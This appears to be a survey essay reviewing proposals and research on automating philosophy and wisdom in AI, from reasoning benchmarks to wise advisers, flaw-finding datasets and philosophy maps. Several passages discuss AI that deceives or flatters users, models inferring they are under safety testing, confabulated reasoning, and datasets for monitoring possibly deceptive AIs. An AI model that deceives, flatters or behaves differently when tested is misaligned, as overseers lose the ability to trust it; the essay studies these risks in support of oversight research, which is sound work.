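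Mathematicians also have a better way to discard bad ideas than philosophers do. Aaronson noted that OpenAI's proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Ruthenis guessed that philosophers work partly by generating ideas almost at random and discarding the bad ones. A proof checker makes the discarding quick and exact in mathematics, but no observation does the same for theories of free will. A program can check that a philosophical argument is valid, but philosophers can still disagree about its premises. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that AI agents are exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify and many approaches can be tried with little effort, but significantly worse than human experts in judgement and reliability.

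### Testing models without an answer key

Cooper and colleagues, who include Chi Nguyen, probably the competition judge, built their index to measure reasoning about questions that have no answer anyone can practically verify. It combines three tests:

| Test | What the model does | What counts as good | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts | Agreement with expert ratings | 60% |
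| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences on related questions, with 567 checks | Logical consistency | 20% |
| DTBench | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory | The correct answer | 20% |

For the consistency test, a researcher might ask one copy of a model how likely A is, and another copy how likely it is that A and B are both true. The second probability should never be higher than the first. The decision theory questions are about situations where someone can predict what a model will do, or where the model deals with near-copies of itself.

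The index runs from 0, the score for random guessing, to 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge of arguments to score about 85 on the first test, which makes the realistic maximum for the whole index about 91. On 10 August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, give or take 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Another model, Claude Fable 5, answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. Random guessing would get 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

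Ruthenis's claim that language models do no philosophical reasoning well was therefore wrong, at least by 2026. But most of a model's score comes from judging arguments that others have written, and none of it from producing new ones. The team can ask a model for a new objection and have a second model rate it, but those results do not yet count toward the score. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and other experts mostly agreed on those they also rated. But if the experts share a blind spot, a model without it would lose points. The index excludes questions whose answers experts dispute. DTBench includes 130 such questions about the model's own attitudes in decision theory, which the team leaves unscored.

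*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort, 2025) tests models on causation, which philosophers define in competing ways. It uses neuron diagrams, drawings in which each dot stands for an event that can trigger or block others. Philosophers use these diagrams to argue about what counts as a cause. Some models reasoned about causes well enough to surprise Vervoort and a co-author. To check the models' answers, the two researchers had to work out a more general definition of "cause" than any they had found in the literature. Much as Ruthenis would have predicted, people defined the concept that the models applied, although the models' answers prompted the new definition.

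Takeshita and Matsuda tried to automate the writing as well. Their system, described in *AI哲学者* ("AI philosopher"), reads a philosophy paper, generates ideas about it and writes a commentary. A language model rated the commentaries as reasonable in structure and consistency of argument, but it may share the faults of the system that wrote them.

### Connecting what a model has read

Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel thought that language models would need a skill they called cross-context deduction to do philosophy well. This means deducing a conclusion from premises found in separate places, such as different training documents. For example, one text might say that a theory implies some claim, and another, on a different subject, might say that the claim is false. A model trained on both texts must combine these premises to reject the theory. They argued that this is probably harder for models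 than related kinds of inference and especially useful in philosophy. They proposed benchmarks for it and training methods that might improve it.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested a closely related skill, inferring the best explanation of something from facts learned in training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions, without examples, of how three invented chatbots behave: Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which it appeared to have acted like one of the chatbots, and asked for its name. It could identify itself as Pangolin but struggled with the other two, and answers full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

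Manley had three objections to the essay:

- Popper and von Stengel used "deduction" in two senses. Sometimes it meant reasoning from the general to the particular, and sometimes reasoning in which the premises guarantee the conclusion. "Socrates is human, therefore something is human" is deduction only in the second sense.
- Philosophy is not especially deductive. Philosophers can usually give the same argument a deductive form with more doubtful premises, or an inductive form with safer premises that do not guarantee the conclusion.
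- "Context" meant a field or source of information for humans, but the text in front of the model for AIs. A human skill at combining fields tells us nothing about the second.

The second objection weakens the case for deduction in particular, but philosophers would still need to combine distant premises, whatever form the argument takes. The third can be partly answered, because different fields usually appear in different training documents. Someone who knew which documents mattered could give them all to the model, and the problem would become an ordinary one, but it is hard to notice that the documents belong together.

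Nguyen liked the approach of picking out a well-defined ability, but guessed that improving this one would do more harm than good by advancing dangerous capabilities. Imran and colleagues give her worry some support by linking the skill to situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which can make it harder to be sure that an AI is safe. For example, a model that had read about safety tests might work out that it was taking one. In their second experiment, GPT-4o also learned Axolotl's behaviour more readily if it had first learned the description, so what a model has read can affect how it responds to later training.

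### Asking whether it would be right

An AI could be good at all of this and still make no moral judgements in the sense Sparks uses in *Machines and Moral Judgment*. A program that sets risk scores makes morally important decisions, and one that follows a moral theory may behave well, but in Sparks's view neither judges anything to be right. Someone who makes a moral judgement can step back from any motive or rule, including the best theory available, and ask whether acting on it would be right.

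Sparks found moral judgements puzzling in two ways. They are like beliefs, because we try to get them right, and like desires, because they move us to act, but on a widely accepted view nothing can be both. Also, whenever an act is right, some ordinary fact makes it right, such as that it keeps a promise, but "right" cannot just mean "keeps a promise", since keeping a promise is sometimes wrong. This is a problem for Ruthenis's account of ethics, because even a perfect summary of what people value would leave open whether they are right to value it.

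Sparks argued that a good AGI would need to be able to ask this question. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has proposed machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn by watching what people do. Sparks objected that whole societies have preferred to keep people in subservient roles because of their race or sex. In his view, evil preferences should not count, even if everyone shares them.

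Sparks looked for a way to build moral judgement in reinforcement learning, which trains a program to maximise a reward. A program with a fixed reward cannot question its goal, so he thought a program that was uncertain about its reward was more promising. Nguyen considered the link between uncertainty and moral reflection dubious, and she seems to be right. A program can be unsure which of two rewards it is maximising without asking whether either is worth having. It is also possible for a person to know what they want and still wonder whether they should want it. In his published essay, Sparks raises the question of what kind of uncertainty would be enough but does not answer it.

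It is also unclear how anyone could tell that a machine had succeeded. RIET Lab distinguishes tests of whether a model's outputs match what people care about from tests of whether it can pick out the morally relevant features of a case, apply a theory to them and justify its verdict. The group found that most existing tests are of the first kind. It thought that output format and task framing explained much of the models' low scores on its own test, which was of the second kind. But even a perfect score on that test would show only skill in applying theories, which Sparks did not count as moral judgement.

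### Handing philosophy over

In *Synthetic Socrates and the Philosophers of the Future*, Licon (2025) assumed that machines will eventually do philosophy better than any human in many respects, and asked how philosophers should respond. He argued that people have handed tasks to others for thousands of years, so philosophers who care about finding deep truths have reason to help create artificial philosophers. In an interview with the University of Maryland, he said that his fellow graduate students had mocked the idea, and that it appeals more to people who think philosophy is about accumulating truths than to those who think it is like therapy.

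Many philosophers reject the first view. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, criticised advocates of AI for assuming that philosophers mainly aim to accumulate important truths, and that it therefore doesn't matter how they reach them. According to the blog, these advocates often compare philosophy with medicine, where people would welcome an effective cancer treatment however researchers had found it.

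The comparison fails even for someone who wants only the truth. Doctors can test a cure on patients without knowing how anyone found it, but nobody can test a theory of right and wrong that way. To judge whether an AI's theory is true, a person has to follow the argument for it or trust the AI because it has done well on other questions. Manley expected people to want to inspect the whole chain of reasoning rather than trust an AI's philosophical hunches. He added that an AI whose reasoning is easier to follow will also do more to improve human reasoning.

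## Proposals to train wise AI or to help people think

After reading the entries, David Manley distinguished two possible aims in automating wisdom or philosophy. One is to make AI wise, or to have it reach philosophical conclusions for people. The other is to improve human thinking, which an AI can help with without being wise. His examples of the second were a map of philosophers' contributions and a system that supports government decisions.

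Manley favoured helping people think. In comments published by AI Impacts, he wrote that the entries had made him more optimistic that developers could make AI wise, but hesitant about whether that would be desirable, partly because of Delaney's case for reasoning that people can check. He also thought that people most urgently need AI's help with alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match what humans want. He guessed that tools for human reasoning could help a good deal with this, and that making AIs wise or good at philosophy would help less. He allowed a possible exception for AIs that reason carefully and legibly about human values, because their work might help people design systems that reflect those values.

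### Four ways to train a wise adviser

Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, pursued the aim that made Manley hesitate. He compared four approaches:

- Imitation learning. Developers choose people they consider wise and train a separate model to imitate each of them.
- Direct training. Developers train a model on examples of wise behaviour and on people's ratings of its answers.
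- Building from principles. Researchers work out what wisdom is and build an AI that gives advice on that basis.
- Supplying many pieces of advice. A model picks relevant principles and anecdotes from a fixed collection, and the user reads them before deciding.

Leong worried that training an AI hard on a target like wisdom might make it work against its users, for example by learning to give advice that only sounds wise. He called his ratings of the four approaches "essentially hot-takes".

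| Approach | Potential | Practicality | Danger of working against users | Coping with new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Depends on who takes part | Training is fairly easy, but good data and accurate copies are hard to get | Lower than with direct training | Probably very good |
| Direct training | Very high | Very practical | High | Debatable |
| Building from principles | High if the theory is complete, much lower if it is partial | Researchers would probably never finish | Lower than with direct training, but still worrying | Possibly the best if complete, with large blind spots if not |
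| Supplying many pieces of advice | Low | Very practical | Limited | Rather poor |

Direct training is the standard way to build a chatbot, and Leong thought that its usual problems would be worse when training for wisdom. Raters disagree about what is wise, and it can take years and many different situations to find out who was right. The wording of a question about wisdom is also especially likely to reveal what the user already believes, so the model can learn to agree with the user. Merging many raters' views is another problem, because Warren Buffett may give wise advice on getting rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual growth, but following a mixture of the two could be foolish.

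Leong thought imitation learning has a safer target because, if the model learns to deceive, it will deceive people about what a certain person would say, which is less harmful than deceiving them about what is true. Developers can also check an imitation more easily than wisdom. They can ask the person, or hold back some of a historical figure's writings and see whether the model predicts them. Living participants could answer the questions the model is least certain about, and write out reasoning they would normally skip. Users could consult several imitations and have them debate. Leong expected people to trust such advisers less blindly, because the advisers would often disagree.

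These checks show whether a copy is accurate, but somebody still has to decide who is wise. Leong replied that direct training involves equally subjective choices, and that a list of names makes them easier to see. That is fair, but an accurate copy of a wise person might still advise badly about situations created by advanced AI. Leong expected the model to learn how a person handles unfamiliar situations as well as their opinions, but withheld writings about the past cannot test this very well.

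He was more pessimistic about the other two approaches. He doubted that even fifty years would be enough to work out the principles of wisdom, since each generation of researchers would find large blind spots in the work of the one before. A fixed collection of advice limits the harm a model can do, but gives the user little help in applying the advice. Letting the model write its own explanations would help, but would also bring back the danger that the fixed collection was meant to avoid.

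Linh Chi Nguyen found this overview more valuable than Leong's argument for imitation learning, which did not convince her. Leong later became less attached to that approach. He led a project on wise AI advisers at AI Safety Camp, a programme for research teams. In 2025 he said he still thought imitation learning was particularly promising, but that it would be arrogant to believe he had found the one right path without much more investigation. He had also found funders more willing to support related work than he had expected, and was putting more effort into building the field. He now wanted people to work on theory and practice at the same time, because those who wait for a finished theory can miss practical obstacles that determine whether a project succeeds.

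### The wisdom explosion

In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong argued that growth in wisdom could be self-reinforcing, because wiser people and AIs are better at telling whose advice is good and which assumptions need questioning. This would resemble an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself and so gets better at making further improvements. Leong preferred a group of cooperating organisations, in which people and AIs made one another wiser, to a process inside a single AI.

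He argued that this was worth trying because wisdom technology should favour careful people. He expected an intelligence explosion to end in catastrophe, most likely because powerful AI would spread through publication and espionage to people who would misuse it. Attackers need to succeed only once, and those who race ahead gain resources while careful people are still working out what to do. By contrast, reckless people are less likely to want wisdom technology, and they would find it harder to build because the process depends partly on the wisdom of the people running it. If they did acquire it, they might not know what to ask, or they might recognise their own foolishness and change course.

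Leong also thought that a wisdom explosion might need only fairly weak models, because the wisest people are not always the cleverest. If so, it could come before an intelligence explosion. He conceded that OpenAI's o1 model, which improves its answers by using more computation, made this less likely. He also conceded that intelligence is easier to train, because developers can use simulators and problems with known solutions.

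The claim about weak models conflicts with the organisers' view that doing wisdom well probably requires general abilities well beyond those of 2024's systems. If the organisers were right, the process couldn't start until people had built much more capable AI. The process could also reinforce poor judgement, because a group might choose advisers who confirm its mistakes and then grow more confident in those mistakes. Leong accepted that a group must start with a minimum of wisdom, but thought this might mean little more than not being too ideological to escape a bad set of ideas. A group without that minimum might not recognise that it lacks it.

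### Teaching models to find mistakes

Gabriel Recchia's proposal lies between Manley's two aims, because it would train AIs in skills related to wisdom so that people can oversee other AIs. In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, he asked what a system would have to be good at if its main job were to monitor powerful AIs that might be deceptive. He named four skills:

- Detecting errors, such as false statements.
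- Detecting misleading arguments, including those that contain only true statements but leave out facts that point the other way.
- Recognising cumulative errors, where each step looks reasonable but the conclusion is wrong.
- Identifying harmful side effects. A business plan might involve buying a large amount of a rare mineral, which sounds sensible until someone notices that it is almost the whole world supply and that certain cancer treatments depend on it.

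Recchia's summary of the essay also mentions task decomposition, which means breaking a large job into smaller ones.

His most detailed plan concerns cumulative errors. Researchers would take arguments known to be correct, ask a language model to insert subtle mistakes that lead to a wrong conclusion, and keep the cases in which the model fails to detect the mistakes. They would then look for ways to tell that an argument contains a mistake without finding the exact step. For example, you can check a solution for x by putting it back into the original equation and seeing whether the two sides match. The researchers would train the model on examples of such checks, including cases with no error, and test it on subjects outside the training.

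That last test matters because a model might become good at finding errors in mathematics but stay bad at finding them in philosophy or economics. Only two of the datasets Recchia discussed marked errors in arguments from premises to a conclusion, and they covered only mathematics and logic.

He acknowledged that people could misuse these skills, and that a dataset on cumulative errors might greatly improve a model's ability to plan. He argued that if a little training can bring out an ability, the model already has it in some form, which means much of the risk already exists. He said this argument would not cover a dataset that gave the model a new ability.

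Nguyen thought the direction was promising but not very original, and wanted Recchia to examine whether wisdom is a subject in which more data helps. Bradford Saad liked that philosophers could already contribute to such datasets.

Recchia went on to build five such datasets with Mangat and other colleagues, and presented them in *FindTheFlaws* (2026). They cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. Each contains questions with long solutions, and experts have either confirmed that a solution is correct or marked where its reasoning fails. The leading models they tested varied widely in how well they found the flaws, and on some tasks human experts beat the best of them. This variation is useful for research on oversight, because a model that does badly on a dataset can judge a more capable model's work, much as a person would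 have to judge an AI that knows more than they do.

These datasets answer Nguyen's complaint that the original essay said too little about what to put in them. But they mostly cover subjects in which experts can agree on what counts as an error, and the organisers were worried about decisions where such agreement is much harder.

### Training AIs to monitor their own thinking

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024, revised December 2025), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argued that the weak point of current AI is metacognition, the monitoring and correcting of one's own thinking. In their account, people need wisdom for problems that they cannot solve by calculation, for example because the values involved have no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, but the rules conflict, as "look before you leap" does with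 "he who hesitates is lost".

Metacognition helps a person choose between the rules, look for missing information and reject a result that makes no sense. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. Their view is close to Ruthenis's definition of wisdom as rules of thumb for judging other rules of thumb, but they put more weight on knowing the limits of one's knowledge and balancing different people's interests.

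They expected these skills to make AI safer in two ways. An AI with a realistic view of its own abilities could anticipate its failures and recognise risky moments. To reduce the danger that a powerful AI pursues the wrong goals, they suggested training AIs to reason well and focusing less on finding the "right" values to give them, because people disagree about values and change them over time. For example, an AI might lean towards doing nothing when an action would be harmful by any one of several conflicting standards.

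Good reasoning could also help an AI achieve bad goals. Johnson and colleagues answered that wiser people tend to care more about the common good, and that wise AIs might too. However, they suggested that people may care about it partly because they deal with the same partners repeatedly and have reputations to protect. An AI that did not depend on others in this way would not have that reason to care.

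They also argued that metacognition would make AI easier to explain, since people need it to justify their decisions even to themselves. It is not known whether people can observe their own reasoning or only infer their reasons afterwards from what they did. If they can observe it, better metacognition in AIs might produce more accurate explanations. Otherwise, it could at best produce more useful reconstructions.

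Developers usually reward a model's outputs, so it may learn to copy a wise person's decisions without learning how that person reached them. Leong's imitation learning could have the same problem, although his plan to collect participants' reasoning might reduce it. Johnson and colleagues suggested asking the model to state its strategy along with its answer, and rewarding it only when both are right. But if the model makes up the strategy after reaching its answer, this would mainly train it to give more convincing explanations.

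To test for wisdom, they would give AIs new versions of the dilemmas that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people, and have human raters score the reasoning. They would add decisions that AIs themselves may face, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. They accepted that no test replaces real-world experience, so they wanted society to introduce such systems slowly.

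The paper supports the organisers' fear that wisdom would lag behind cleverness. Its evidence is that language models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and that they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. This shows a weakness in the models studied by 2025, but not that the gap will last.

### Mapping philosophy

To help people think, Richard Yetter Chappell proposed an AI that would map every paper in PhilPapers, a large database of philosophy, by what it contributes and which papers it cites. Readers could see the main divisions in a debate and the unanswered objections. Universities and colleagues could then give philosophers more credit for filling a real gap and less for publishing whatever gets past a journal's referees. He also proposed publishing papers first and reviewing them afterwards, since online publishing is cheap. Stephen Downes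 found both arguments sound, and observed that they apply to any discipline and that a later article responding to a paper can serve as a review.

Maximilian Noichl built a small version of such a map and described it in the essay that AI Impacts published. He collected papers on the philosophy of AI from an open archive and ten well-regarded journals. After he removed unusable texts, 1,025 articles remained. One language model searched them for phrases that might name a philosophical position. OpenAI's GPT-4o then listed the positions each article discussed. For each position, it recorded a definition drawn from the text, the passage that showed the author's view, and a score from −1 (against) to 1 (for). This produced 6,059 distinct positions.

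Noichl then mapped the articles, placing those on similar subjects close together and those that took opposite sides farther apart. Papers about the mind, the moral status of AI and its effects on society fell in different regions of the map. The map also separated supporters and opponents of the Chinese room argument, a thought experiment meant to show that a computer could follow rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese.

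Saad, who wanted more practical work, was happy to see someone automate something philosophical. Noichl judged the map by whether its structure looked sensible, and gave no error rate for the positions that GPT-4o extracted. The map also shows less than Yetter Chappell wanted, because a record of who accepts an argument does not show whether anyone has answered it. Deciding what counts as an answer takes philosophical judgement, so a map that guided careers would need more of that judgement than Manley's description suggests, or people would have to check it.

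PhilLit, a 2026 AI tool with a more modest purpose, surveys literature for philosophers. Its makers said in Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* that users should treat its output as a starting point and still read the papers and form their own views. Nguyen liked Yetter Chappell's ideas but thought they were not the most relevant to making AGI go well.

### Charting the support for a belief

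Paal Fredrik S. Kvarberg wanted AI to help people work out how well their evidence supports what they believe. His method uses Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which arrows join claims or events without forming a loop, generally with tables of probabilities (LibreTexts, *Bayesian network theory*). Given the values of some claims or events, a program can calculate how likely the others are.

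Here is a small example with made-up numbers. An official initially thinks that a tutoring scheme is as likely to work as not. A study then finds that it works. Such a study has an 80% chance of a positive result if the scheme works and a 20% chance if it doesn't, so the probability that the scheme works becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose that the official hasn't seen the study but has read two newspaper articles, both of which report its result accurately. Someone who took them for two independent studies would calculate

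(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94.

The network has one arrow from the scheme to the study and others from the study to the articles. The calculation then gives 80% no matter how many newspapers repeat the result.

Drawing such networks is hard for beginners. Kvarberg thought AI could do or support several of the steps, including linking evidence to the claims that matter for a decision. Users could then ask to see the support for any key premise. He built prototypes and ran experiments with them. Nguyen admired this work but doubted that the tool would have a big impact.

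The result depends on whether the arrows and numbers are correct. If an AI left out the study and drew an arrow from the scheme straight to each article, the program would count the articles as independent evidence and wrongly give 94%. But a reader could find that mistake in the diagram more easily than a mistake in an adviser's intuition.

### Advising governments and running research

Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley considered what governments would need from AI advisers once developers had dealt with made-up facts, bias and weak reasoning. They wanted systems that also answer the questions officials should have asked but didn't. Institutions that already advise governments, such as the research organisation RAND, would start with AIs that summarise and clarify experts' views. Later the AIs would guide and reframe discussions, and might eventually provide most of the expert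 discussion behind a decision.

Nguyen agreed that governments should adopt cheap tools for better decisions, but found the proposal neither very new nor concrete enough to make the work much easier. The proposal's last stage also goes beyond Manley's aim of supporting human thinking. An AI that chooses which questions officials consider strongly influences their decisions, so it needs good judgement.

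RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) lists uses of AI that are mostly closer to the early stages, such as comparing policies, forecasting which will succeed and consulting the public. These all help with questions that officials already have. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* describes AI's progress in government as limited even for such uses.

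Jordan Arel proposed a new organisation to study threats to humanity's survival and ways to make AI wiser. Its staff would build AI workflows, in which language models carry out a fixed series of steps, and automate more of their own research as the workflows improved. The organisation could then set up the projects its staff recommended, or pass them to others. Leong hoped for a wisdom explosion in a similar mixture of people and AIs. Nguyen found Arel's plan reasonable but fairly vague.

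Arel argued that people could understand such a system unusually well, because all its reasoning would be in ordinary language except what happens inside the underlying model. That exception is large. Staff could read and correct everything one step passes to the next, which is an advantage over a single unexplained answer. But Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models make up accounts of their own reasoning, so the text might not show why a model recommended one project over another.
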